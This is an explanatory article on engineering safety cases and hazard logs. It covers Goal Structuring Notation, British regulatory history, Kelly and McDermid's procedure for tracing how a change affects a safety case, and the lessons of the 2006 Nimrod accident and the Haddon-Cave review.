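# Tracking hazards, evidence and doubts in a safety case through a system's life

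## Safety cases and hazard logs, 1965 to the 1990s

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes it, usually for a regulator or customer who must decide whether the system may operate. British law and defence contracts have required safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil and gas installations, railways and military equipment. Developers of machine-learning products and general-purpose AI models have more recently begun to write them.

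A safety case goes out of date when engineers alter the system, operators find new uses for it, or a failure in service shows that an estimate was wrong. To keep its argument true, people have to know which hazards it covers, what evidence it rests on and which questions are still open. The basic tool for this is the hazard log, a controlled record in which every identified hazard has its own numbered entry.

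### The vocabulary

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions. On a passenger train with powered doors, one hazard is a door that is unlocked while the train is moving. If nobody leans on the door, the train may reach the next station without harm to anyone. A *cause* is whatever brings the hazard about, such as a broken wire that makes the speed sensor read zero. An *accident* is the event that does the harm, such as a passenger falling onto the track. *Risk* combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A *control* is a measure that reduces the risk, such as a second speed sensor with its own wiring. These definitions are close to those in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), though its definition of a hazard also includes items, events and activities.

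A second group of terms describes the argument. A *claim* is a statement about the system that the safety case must support. *Evidence* is a test, analysis, inspection or operating record offered to support a claim. An *argument* is a connected series of claims meant to establish an overall claim, and an *assumption* is a statement the author relies on but deliberately leaves unsupported. Engineers keep all of these as *safety artefacts*, which are records with an identifier and a version number, so that one record can refer unambiguously to another.

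Kelly (2003) argued in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that a safety case needs both argument and evidence, since otherwise the argument is unfounded or the evidence unexplained. Kelly also stressed two parts of the definition of a safety case that are easy to overlook. The definition includes the word "acceptably" because absolute safety is unattainable, so a safety case's author needs a standard of tolerable risk to argue against. It specifies a context because almost anything, even a house brick, is dangerous in the wrong setting.

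Many safety cases set out their argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The reference definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains. The following invented example shows how GSN works, using three nodes.

| Node | Symbol | Text | Link |
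|---|---|---|---|
| G1, a goal (GSN's word for a claim) | Rectangle | A passenger door cannot unlock while the train is moving faster than 5 km/h | |
| C1, a context | Box with rounded ends | Door control unit build 2.3, fitted to train type T | Arrow with a hollow head, from G1 to C1 ("in context of") |
| Sn1, a solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Door interlock test report TR-112 | Arrow with a solid head, from G1 to Sn1 ("supported by") |

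Whoever draws this diagram asserts that the test report is enough to establish the claim for this build on this train. SCSC says explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true; the diagram only lays out the author's reasoning so that a reader can challenge it.

Larger diagrams break a goal into sub-goals. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how the sub-goals together support the goal above them. An oval marked "A" holds an assumption, which applies to the whole argument beneath the node it joins. An oval marked "J" holds a justification, which applies only to the node it joins. A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy means the author has not yet developed that line of argument. The notation forbids loops, so no goal can support itself.

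### How Britain came to require safety cases

The practice is oldest in the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires every nuclear plant to have a licence before it operates. In *Safety Cases*, a history of the British rules, Wilkinson (2002) explained that the duty to write a safety case comes from the conditions attached to that licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) points its inspectors to three of these conditions. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Conditions 14 and 15 legally require operators to have arrangements for producing safety cases and for reviewing and reassessing them periodically.

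Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. In 1974 a badly executed modification to a chemical plant at Flixborough let several tonnes of cyclohexane escape, and the resulting explosion killed 28 people. Ten years later, after another disaster at Seveso in Italy and a European directive, the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations required manufacturers to write a safety report on their dangerous substances, the accidents these might cause and the measures against them. Wilkinson calls this radical for its time, because manufacturers had to assess their own sites.

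The offshore industry had stayed outside these rules. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform was destroyed in the North Sea and 167 men died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in November 1990 with 106 recommendations, all of which the government accepted, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. Barrell (1992), the official in charge of offshore safety at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that an onshore report only had to give certain information, whereas an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate, and the regulator then had to accept or refuse it. The operator had to show that it had identified every hazard capable of causing a major accident, evaluated the risks and reduced them to a level "as low as reasonably practicable"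 (ALARP). Under this test an operator can decline a precaution whose cost is out of proportion to the risk, but it has to prove that this is so. Barrell also insisted that operators would have to keep reviewing the safety case so that it matched what really happened on the platform.

Wilkinson notes that once the regulator has accepted a safety case, it is an offence to run the installation in any way other than the case describes. An operator that modifies its platform without updating the safety case is therefore breaking the law as well as losing track of its hazards. Wilkinson also describes a 1970s platform that its operator had modified to take an extra pipeline. The operator realised only while preparing the safety case that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves. Fixing this cost about £6 million. This is one anecdote from an official who favoured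 the system, with no count of how often such discoveries occurred, but it shows how a modification can create an unrecorded hazard.

Railways came next, with the Railway (Safety Case) Regulations 1994. Kelly names the Clapham rail disaster alongside Piper Alpha as a spur to the new regime. In both cases, according to Kelly, the companies had safety standards and had not ignored safety, but they had failed to show that they had thought about it systematically. The armed forces added safety cases to their procurement rules at about the same time, in a ship safety handbook of January 1996, Defence Standard 00-56 of December 1996 on safety management and Defence Standard 00-55 of August 1997 on software. Standard 00-55 called for three successive issues of a software safety case: a preliminary one after the requirements review, an interim one after the first design work and an operational one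 just before service. One reason for starting early was to avoid expensive redesign. Kelly cites a plant at Sellafield, the nuclear site in north-west England, whose designers twice finished a firm proposal before anyone considered the safety case, and twice had to redesign it.

### What goes into a hazard log

Kelly treats the hazard log, defined in Defence Standard 00-56 in 1996, as the main record of information about hazards, which the safety case then summarises. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) sets out the current rules for British defence projects in enough detail to serve as a model. It suggests dividing the log into five parts.

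The first part of the hazard log identifies the system, its scope of use, its safety requirements and the scheme for classifying risks. The second lists possible accidents, each with a reference number, a severity category and the hazards that can lead to it. The third lists the hazards, each with a reference number, a description, the related severity, probability targets, a predicted probability, a statement of whether the risk needs further reduction, and either the action taken or the reason for taking none. The fourth states the system's overall risk class, and the fifth is a journal of entries, reports and committee minutes. The records link many-to-many, since one hazard can have several causes and lead to several accidents, and one control can act on more than one hazard. The log must also show which controls are in place and which are only planned.

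Most of the entries have traditionally come from two methods. *Fault tree analysis* starts from one hazard and works backwards, through AND and OR gates, to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For the train door, one branch might require both speed sensors to fail at the same time, while another might require only that someone left a manual release open.

*Failure modes and effects analysis* works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and follows each failure forward to its effects. A broken sensor wire, for example, gets a row in the table. If the break would unlock a door while the vehicle is moving, the analyst has found either a new hazard or a new cause of a known one.

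No single technique is powerful enough to use alone, according to Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, an account of industrial practice in the 1990s. A project would run several analyses that fed results to one another, and the main link between them was the hazard log, which the three authors thought rather coarse for the job. They reported "surprising inconsistencies" between analyses in real safety cases. (Both methods above also look chiefly at failures. STPA, a later technique, looks for unsafe interactions between parts that may all be working.)

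The entry below is invented. It follows the defence fields, with a row added for the claim that depends on the hazard.

| Field | Entry H-017, version 4 |
|---|---|
| System and scope | Door control unit build 2.3 on train type T, passenger service |
| Hazard | A passenger door is unlocked while the train is moving faster than 5 km/h |
| Causes | C-031: a broken wire makes a speed sensor read zero. C-032: a software fault sends a false unlock command. C-033: depot staff leave the manual release open |
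| Accident | A-004: a passenger falls from a moving train. Severity: catastrophic |
| Target | Random hardware failures: fewer than 1 occurrence in 10 million operating hours. Design and software flaws: Safety Integrity Level 3, a grade of development rigour |
| Prediction | Random hardware failures only: 4 occurrences in 100 million operating hours (fault tree FT-009, version 2) |
| Controls in place | K-051: second speed sensor with separate wiring (owner: door supplier). K-052: hardware lock that ignores the software while either sensor shows movement (owner: door supplier) |
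| Control planned | K-053: daily depot check that the manual release is shut (owner: operator's maintenance manager) |
| Further action | Yes. The operator has yet to issue the procedure for K-053 |
| ALARP justification | Provisional. The team rejected a third sensor because it would do nothing about C-033 (design note DN-040) |
| Evidence | Fault tree FT-009; failure modes table FM-006; interlock test report TR-112 |
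| Dependent claim | G1 in the train safety case |
| Status | Open |
| Journal | 3 March 1998: analyst raises entry at preliminary hazard analysis. 18 June: supplier adds K-051 and K-052. 9 September: test team issues TR-112. 22 September: safety committee declines to close the entry while K-053 is outstanding (minute 14) |

The prediction is well within the target, but it covers only random hardware failures, which in this case means the broken wire. It leaves out the software fault and the open manual release. The entry is still open because the manual release has no working control yet.

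The entry also lists no owner for the hazard itself. Many organisations do assign one, but the Ministry of Defence argues against it because a hazard usually has several kinds of control, delivered by different people. A design change may fall to the main contractor, a training topic to the training authority and an operating procedure to the user. Each agreed control therefore has its own owner, and only the official with overall authority for the project is responsible for all the controls together.

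### Opening, updating and closing an entry

Each project defines its own list of statuses when it sets up the log, but the most important are "open" and "closed". Under the Ministry of Defence procedure, a hazard stays open, and its ALARP argument stays provisional, until someone has confirmed that every action to reduce the risk is satisfactorily complete, so a promise to write a procedure is not enough. To close H-017, the operator would have to issue the depot check and the maintenance manager would have to confirm that the depots carry it out. The closure entry then cites the evidence and records the final ALARP justification.

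Only one person, the log administrator, can add, edit or close entries in the hazard log, and everyone else has read-only access. The administrator does not decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Ministry of Defence expects the contractor's safety management plan to name who may accept risks in each category, and a safety committee endorses the periodic reports that engineers draw from the log. Separating record-keeping from risk acceptance makes it harder for an engineer under schedule pressure to quietly close an awkward entry.

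Equipment should not normally enter service, or even trials, until the responsible authority has formally declared its risks ALARP. In exceptional military circumstances, and under strict guidelines, the authority may make that declaration while some controls are still outstanding. The hazard log then matters more than usual, because it records which controls are missing.

The log starts at the earliest stage of a project and stays with the system for life, even when control of it passes from the contractor to the team that supports the equipment in service. The Ministry of Defence lists the occasions for an update:

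- someone identifies a relevant hazard or possible accident, through analysis or because the design, a procedure or the operating environment has changed;
- a relevant incident occurs, including one during a test or demonstration;
- new information about a known hazard, incident or accident comes to light, or someone issues or reissues a safety document.

In addition to these, regular reviews check that the hazards are under control and that the argument in the safety case still holds.

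Nobody deletes an entry from the hazard log. If a hazard turns out not to matter, the administrator closes its entry, marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and records why. One reason is accountability, since the log shows who decided what and when, and lawyers may one day ask for it. Another is that staff move on, and a later project facing similar hazards may need the record.

The best reason to keep closed entries is that the conditions that justified closing them can change. Suppose the train team closes an entry about doors freezing shut because the train will run only in a mild climate. Ten years later, the operator leases the train to a railway in northern Norway. An engineer who searches the log will find the hazard and see that the reason for dismissing it no longer holds. If someone had deleted the entry, the engineer could not tell whether the first team had ruled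 out ice or had never thought of it.

*The Hazard Log*, a chapter in a handbook on safety cases, recommends recording even hazards that seem incredible, since one of the worst things anyone can say after an accident is that nobody had thought it could happen. But a log that holds everything is long, and the Ministry of Defence warns that too much poorly structured material can hide the hazards the log is meant to track. Badly defined early entries are also laborious to reorganise, because the audit trail must record every change, so the team has to settle the log's structure before entering data.

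### An inventory and an argument

A hazard log is an inventory that can record, for example, that H-017 has three causes and three controls and that one control is missing. A safety case has to show why the controls, taken together, make the train acceptably safe, and much of what it needs does not fit naturally in a list of hazards. The minimum contents in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) include evidence that the safety requirements were the right ones, that the people in key roles were competent and that the project complied with the law.

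In practice, the boundary between the log and the safety argument is unclear. The same ministry's log procedure describes the log as the primary source of the safety argument, and acknowledges that some people find the name misleading for a record that covers the whole safety programme. But a safety case can have a full log and still contain little argument. Kelly had reviewed safety cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables but almost nothing on how these related to the safety objectives. Wilson and colleagues found that they invariably had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the reasoning, though it was often convincing.

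An argument without its log also fails, because it can look complete when its evidence is not. The three-node diagram of the train door has a claim, a context and a test report. The claim is that a door cannot unlock in motion, but the interlock test does not cover a manual release that somebody left open. That hazard appears in entry H-017 of the log but not in the diagram.

An argument over hazards usually links a safety case to its hazard log. The author claims that the system is safe because the project has dealt with each identified hazard, and cites the log as context to show which hazards those are. One of the SCSC examples attaches to this kind of strategy the assumption that the team has identified all credible hazards. The whole argument depends on that assumption, but the log cannot prove it because it has no entry for a hazard that nobody thought of.

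The link between the hazard log and the safety case was also hard to maintain. Safety cases of the 1990s were mostly single linear documents that summarised and cited many others. Wilson and colleagues observed that, without good software, only rigorous human review could keep the links between these documents consistent. When a hazard log entry such as H-017 changed, somebody had to read through the safety case to find which claims the change affected.

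## Working out what a change does to a safety case, 1998 to 2004

By the 1990s, British rules required companies to keep their safety cases up to date but gave little advice on how to do it. The railway regulations of 1994 called for revision "whenever it is appropriate". Under Defence Standard 00-55, software developers had to check any change in a system's deployment against the assumptions in its safety case. Kelly and McDermid set out a procedure in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, which they presented at a conference in Toulouse in 1999, a year after Kelly's doctoral thesis on managing safety cases. They published a longer version in 2001.

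Rolls-Royce funded the work. From published papers and discussions with the company's safety engineers, Kelly and McDermid identified four problems:

- Engineers do not always recognise that a change matters. A small change in a system's role, or in how operators behave, can look harmless and still undermine the argument.
- They find the first effect of a change and miss the knock-on effects, because a safety case written as plain text hides which claims depend on which.
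- They do not justify their response, which can be anything from doing nothing to revising the whole safety case. Without a recorded reason, nobody can check that the response was enough.
- The safety case leaves out information they need. Authors often treated the context as common knowledge and left assumptions unstated, so tracing a change took detective work.

### The safety case as a configuration

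Engineers already used *configuration management* to control changes to hardware and software. They gave each part of a product an identifier and recorded how the parts fitted together at a given date. Kelly and McDermid applied this to the safety argument. Each node in a GSN diagram becomes a *configuration item*, and each arrow between nodes becomes a *configuration relationship*. The *configuration* is all the requirements, argument, evidence and context, and the links between them, at one point in time.

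The train door diagram, for example, has three items and two relationships. If the supplier releases build 2.4 of the door control unit, someone has to update the context node, which names build 2.3. The diagram then has a new version, even if nobody edits anything else, and the arrow from the claim to the test report is in question because the test was done on build 2.3 and may not apply to build 2.4.

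Kelly and McDermid expected every challenge to a safety case to come through its requirements, evidence or context, because these come from outside the argument that connects them. They marked the affected node with a cross.

| What changes | Example | Where the first cross goes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Aviation authorities add a rule about accidental thrust reverser deployment after the Lauda Air accident | The top goal, or the context node that cites the rules |
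| Evidence | Service records contradict a failure rate in a fault tree | The solution node that cites the fault tree |
| Context | Operators want to run Britain's Magnox nuclear reactors beyond their planned life | The context or assumption node that states the planned life |

This leaves a reader who finds a bad step in the reasoning itself with no obvious place to start, although the notation allows a cross on an arrow.

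### The damage and recovery phases

In the damage phase, engineers find out what a change has done to the argument. In the recovery phase, they repair it. Kelly and McDermid mention six steps but number only five. Their own worked example does have six, because it repeats step 2 for the repair:

1. Recognise that something in the world challenges the safety case.
2. Find the node that the challenge affects and put a cross on it.
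3. Follow the links from that node to see what else the challenge may affect.
4. Decide on a repair.
5. Go back to step 2 and treat the repair as a change in its own right, since it may damage other parts of the argument.
6. Restore the damaged argument, working down from the highest damaged claim to the evidence.

Step 3 has two rules. A challenge to a goal, strategy or solution calls into question its links to the nodes above that rely on it, to the nodes below that support it, and to its context. A challenge to a context node or an assumption extends further, to every node that cites it and everything below those nodes.

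These rules are deliberately pessimistic. Taken literally, they would spread a single cross to every node in a connected diagram. They show where damage is possible, and an engineer has to judge at each link whether it is real. Kelly and McDermid recommended recording the reason for each "no impact" decision, because a wrong one stops the search before it reaches any damage further along. They built the rules into a program called the Safety Argument Manager, which prompts the engineer to consider every potential effect but lets them choose which path to follow. They found such a tool vital for all but trivially simple examples.

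### A wrong failure rate in a control system

Kelly and McDermid illustrated GSN with an argument for a computer-based control system that has three hazards, H1, H2 and H3. Kelly still taught with the same diagram a decade later, in *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011). The node numbers below are added for reference.

| Node | Text | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The control system is safe | G2, G3 |
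| G2 | All identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated | G4, G5, G6 |
| G3 | The software has been developed to an integrity level appropriate to the hazards | G7, G8 |
| G4 | H1 has been eliminated | Sn1: formal verification (mathematical proof about the design) |
| G5 | H2 has a probability below 1 in a million per year | Sn2: fault tree analysis |
| G6 | H3 has a probability below 1 in a thousand per year | Sn2: fault tree analysis |
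| G7 | The primary protection system has been developed to integrity level 4 | Sn3: records of the development process |
| G8 | The secondary protection system has been developed to integrity level 2 | Sn4: records of the development process |

Three context nodes complete the top of the diagram. C1, which applies to both G2 and G3, cites the hazard analysis that produced the list of hazards. C2 gives the tolerable risk levels for G2, and C3 gives the integrity level guidelines for G3. G5 uses a figure of 1 in a million per year because that is the limit for a catastrophic hazard, as recorded in justification J1.

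Suppose that H2 occurs when a pump overspeeds and a cut-off valve then sticks. (These details and the numbers that follow are invented.) The fault tree assumes that the pump overspeeds once in 100 years and that the valve sticks once in 20,000 uses. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 occurrences per million years, half the limit.

**Step 1.** Maintenance staff test the valves 5,000 times and they stick twice, a rate of once in 2,500 uses. If the original rate were right, the chance of two or more failures would be only about 3%, so the engineers decide to take the new rate seriously.

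**Step 2.** The valve's failure rate comes from a failure modes table, which has no node in the diagram. Kelly and McDermid warned that GSN does not show links between pieces of evidence, so engineers have to work these out first. The analyst enters the new rate in the fault tree, gets 4 occurrences per million years, and marks Sn2 with a cross.

**Step 3.** Sn2 supports both G5 and G6. The analyst checks the fault tree for H3, finds that the valve does not appear in it, and records "no impact" against G6. G5 fails because 4 per million years is four times the limit. G2 requires the team to have dealt with all the hazards, so it fails too. G1 fails with it, and the operator can no longer support the claim that the control system is safe. A sticking valve does not affect how the software was developed, so the analyst records "no impact" against G3.

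**Step 4.** Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the team could weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. The team cannot weaken the requirement, because J1 fixes the limit for catastrophic hazards. The operator could restrict the context by running the pump more slowly. If that cut overspeeds to one in 500 years, the estimate would be 0.8 per million years, which is just acceptable, but output would fall. More tests might show that both stuck valves came from one bad batch, but the tests would take months. The team decides instead to add a second valve from another manufacturer. Dirty fluid could jam both valves at once, so the analysts assume that one failure in ten affects the pair. The new estimate is about 0.4 per million years.

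Step 2 is repeated because the software now has to command two valves. The proof in Sn1 and the development records in Sn3 both concern the old software, so each gets a cross. The new valve might also close when it should stay open. This could be a new hazard, so C1, the list of hazards, gets a cross too. Because C1 applies to G2 and G3, everything below them inherits the challenge, and a repair to one number has reopened nearly the whole argument.

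**Step 5.** The team repeats the hazard analysis and finds no new hazard. It also reruns the proof and checks the development records for the revised software. The engineers then work down from G1. The wording of G1, G2 and G5 can stay the same, since 0.4 is below the limit. Sn1, Sn2, Sn3 and C1 must cite the new versions of their documents. Once each link holds again, the engineers can remove the crosses and add the second valve to H2's entry in the hazard log.

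Kelly and McDermid supported the method with worked examples like this one and their own experience. They did not report testing whether engineers who used it missed fewer effects than those who read through the text. Later tools and studies of change impact began to address this gap.

### Building an argument that can absorb change

Kelly and McDermid also looked for features that help an argument withstand a challenge. One is a safety margin, which they compared to the crumple zone of a car. If the original fault tree for H2 had predicted 0.1 occurrences per million years instead of 0.5, the new valve data would have raised the figure to 0.8. G5 would still have been true, so the new data would not have affected the argument any further.

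The other is diverse evidence, which they illustrated with a nuclear reactor's computer-based trip system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. The system had to respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of the program code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. In their scenario, engineers later find a flaw in the code analysis tool, but the test results still support the response-time claim by a wide margin.

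The operator could then accept the weaker argument, save the repair for a later batch of changes, or fix the tool and repeat the analysis. Kelly and McDermid thought repeating the analysis was probably the most effective option. If the new analysis gave 2.9 seconds, the engineers would have to restate the 2.7-second claim, but the 5-second claim above it would still be true. The new analysis would also depend on the old assumption that the instruction times fed into it were correct, so the engineers would have to check that they still were.

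The tests do not fully replace the analysis, because they record only the slowest response among the cases tried, and a slower one may exist. Kelly and McDermid accepted that the argument would be "weaker and more questionable" without the analysis, but they gave no rule for how long an operator may run a plant with that weaker argument.

Margins can also hide a gradual loss of safety. An engineer may correctly record "no impact" for each of several small changes without noticing that together they have used up the margin. ONR lists failing to consider the cumulative effect of modifications as a common fault in nuclear safety cases. It also warns that authors sometimes add caution to cover one uncertainty and later use it to make up for a different weakness.

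### Changes that nobody notices

Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. Kelly and McDermid describe a buzzer that sounds in the cab of a British train when the driver passes a signal at danger. The safety argument relies on drivers to notice the buzzer and act. If it sounds more often than it needs to, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex and carry on. Part of the argument is then false, even though the train and the signals are the same and nobody has filed a change request.

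Kelly and McDermid add that the assumption about drivers may be only implicit. An engineer who sees from the cab what is happening then has no node to put a cross on. If the argument had an assumption node reading "drivers respond to the buzzer", a cross there would spread to the claim that relied on it and to everything below that claim. Kelly later wrote that teams who leave the safety argument until after the design can lose track of why they made their design decisions, which is a reason to write such assumptions down early.

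The standards of the time relied on reporting systems to catch changes. Defence Standard 00-55 required contractors to record, investigate and correct any incident that might affect safety. Such a system would miss a driver who cancels a buzzer on an uneventful day, because no incident has occurred. Finding the problem would require counting the cancellations and comparing them with what the safety case assumes, which is closer to later methods of monitoring in operation. Even reported incidents may take a long time to reach the safety case. ONR observes that operators usually consider incidents during long-term periodic reviews, and it wants a more direct link to the safety case.

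*MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, makes specific people, called evidence owners, responsible for noticing weaknesses in the safety argument. They have to know that the argument depends on their routine work, and they have the authority to report its weaknesses. Under the manual, safety cases should also state the intended operations and environments explicitly, so that people can more easily see when a new use falls outside the argument. Both measures would help with the buzzer only if someone had first written down that the argument depends on how drivers behave.

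A safety case can even go out of date when the system and its users stay the same. The book chapter *Maintenance of the Safety Case* points out that an ALARP argument depends on the cost of further precautions. An operator may reasonably have rejected remote-controlled robots for detecting poisonous air because they were too expensive. If the price falls far enough, that reason no longer holds.

The same chapter estimates that a safety case nobody uses stays valid for perhaps a year. By then key staff have left, new products or procedures have come in, or people have started to use the equipment differently. The abstract gives no data for this estimate. It also argues that an out-of-date safety case is worse than none, because people without a risk analysis tend to be wary, while people with an old one tend to believe it still applies.

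Kelly returned to the problem in January 2008 in a short article, *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which listed seven traps for people who write safety cases. ONR reproduces the list for its inspectors. One trap is "safety case shelf-ware", a safety case that is put on a shelf and never touched again. Kelly considered a safety case to have failed if it was so hard to get at or use that "we are happy never to refer to it again". The change process cannot keep a shelved safety case up to date, because nobody will compare a new valve failure rate or a driver's habit with an argument they have never read.

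## The Nimrod accident and the dispute over whether safety cases work, 2006 to 2026

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet only the year before. The case's hazard log had an entry, H73, for the kind of fire that destroyed the aircraft.

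In December 2007 the Defence Secretary ordered an independent review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge. Its terms of reference, reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, covered the hazard analysis, the safety case and the aircraft's maintenance. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the review took about 20 months and involved interviews with hundreds of witnesses. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

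### How the fire started

Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, so the cause is a reconstruction. Haddon-Cave placed the fire in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a compartment on the right-hand side of the aircraft that should have held no fuel. He traced it to three design decisions, made about ten years apart:

- In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, a hot-air pipe that passed through the bay.
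- In about 1979 British Aerospace added a cooling pack that drew on this duct, so the duct was now routinely hot in flight.
- In about 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. During refuelling, a tank could overflow through a valve just forward of the bay. The fuel could then run back along the fuselage and get in through joints and seals.

Haddon-Cave judged an overflow the most likely source of the fuel, ahead of a leaking pipe coupling. If he was right, no part of the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* notes that in this scenario both the valve and the duct worked as designed. Fault trees and failure modes tables are poorly suited to finding such a hazard, because analysts use them mainly to look for things that fail. To find this one, an analyst would have had to ask what happens when a working valve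 sits just in front of a working hot duct.

Kelly and McDermid's change procedure might have caught the 1979 or 1989 modification, but the Nimrod had no safety case at the time. Regulations did not require one for military aircraft until September 2002.

### Hazard H73

BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

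The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors in what they wrote about this part of the aircraft:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the zone | The zone had neither |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only during engine start | The duct was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
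| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and operational aircraft had one a fortnight by 2006 |
| No mention of the risk from the valve forward of the bay | Earlier flights had shown that fuel from the valve could get back into the fuselage |

The statement about engine start may have been more accurate before 1979. Anyone who had flown the aircraft recently could have corrected the statement, but the authors got too little help from the people who operated and maintained the aircraft.

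BAE Systems did not finish assessing H73. It left 40% of all the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These figures cannot be added because the groups overlapped, with H73 in both. Many open entries had only a vague recommendation that somebody should do further work.

At handover meetings in 2004, according to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The project team could have found this out from BAE's reports but did not read them carefully. QinetiQ's representatives had not read any of the reports, but both organisations signed off the work.

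The project team then had to decide what to do about the unfinished entries. It classed H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that George Baber, who led the team, later told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. Nobody doubted that such an explosion would be catastrophic, so the classification depended on its likelihood. The safety case had described fuel leaks as improbable "from in-service data", although the service records showed the opposite.

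Another warning came in November 2004, when the duct to the cooling pack burst on a different Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The ministry's current rules would require an update to the hazard log after such an incident.

### What better records could have changed

The Nimrod log worked up to a point, since somebody had identified the fire hazard, numbered it and left it open. Better record-keeping could have helped after that. If the entry had cited the 1979 modification, a reviewer could have seen that the duct was in use after engine start. If the leak rate had been linked to the maintenance records, the first person to follow the link would have found the error. A count of open hazards on the front page of the handover report would have made the unfinished work much harder to hide.

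The safety case could be fully accessed from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton. The operators at RAF Kinloss were best placed to correct the entry, but they never saw it because they did not know the safety case existed.

Better records would have done less to prevent the failures of judgement. The project team had a relatively junior person manage the safety case without adequate supervision. It did not follow its own safety management plan or properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the result. Even if a log records that somebody moved a hazard from "Open" to "Tolerable" without new evidence, someone still has to read the entry and object.

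The incentives also discouraged objections. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave concluded that financial targets had displaced airworthiness as the priority. He also found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because of a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying.

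That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The fleet had flown with all three design features for only about 15 years when the team classed H73 as tolerable. The fleet had also lost aircraft before, including XW666, whose crew had to ditch because they could not put out a fire that followed electrical and mechanical failures.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of XV230. Nobody can test this, but it is plausible, because several of the errors were easy to check and the first two phases should have exposed them, leaving the project more than a year to check them. Better tracking alone would probably not have been enough, since neither the project team nor QinetiQ had properly read the records they already had.

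### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave recommended a new military airworthiness system under an independent authority, based on four principles: leadership, independence, people and simplicity. He also wanted the ministry to write its safety cases in-house and rename them "risk cases", so that their authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) returned to his six principles for a risk case, which should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

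These principles respond to many faults he had found in safety cases generally. Many were too long and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Outside consultants sometimes wrote them without visiting the aircraft. Auditors tended to check compliance with the process and seldom judged the quality of the argument. Safety cases for old aircraft often described the original design and ignored the effects of age.

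The government adopted the institutional changes quickly. In December 2009, Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth told the House of Commons about plans for a military aviation authority, changes to airworthiness management and a different relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). DE&S, the ministry's equipment organisation, counts the creation of the Military Aviation Authority among the review's most significant results.

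The new name did not catch on. The authority's own manual uses the term "safety cases" and lists Haddon-Cave's criticisms as pitfalls. The nuclear regulator, ONR, also kept the old term and put the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix for its inspectors.

Some of the old faults also persisted. The Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases were "all too often" just stores of evidence, with nothing linking the evidence to the claims. It commissioned a study, which reported in October 2016, seven years after the Nimrod review. The study recommended regulations that would define a safety case as an argument, developed in its operating context and maintained throughout the aircraft's life. The authority accepted the recommendation.

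### The confirmation-bias objection

Haddon-Cave also complained that people writing safety cases set out to argue that a system was safe, when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a similar objection in papers published in 2011 and 2020.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises three of her criticisms. The best known is about *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached and to overlook evidence against it. An engineer who has to show that a train door is safe will naturally collect interlock tests that passed, but may not think to ask depot staff how often they leave the manual release open, because the answer could only weaken the case.

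Leveson also objected to safety cases that companies write after the design is finished. By then a serious problem is expensive to fix, so companies are under more pressure to argue it away. In 2008 Kelly had called the result an "apologetic safety case", whose author admits that something does not quite work and then explains why this is acceptable. Leveson further complained that companies write many safety cases only to satisfy a requirement for a document.

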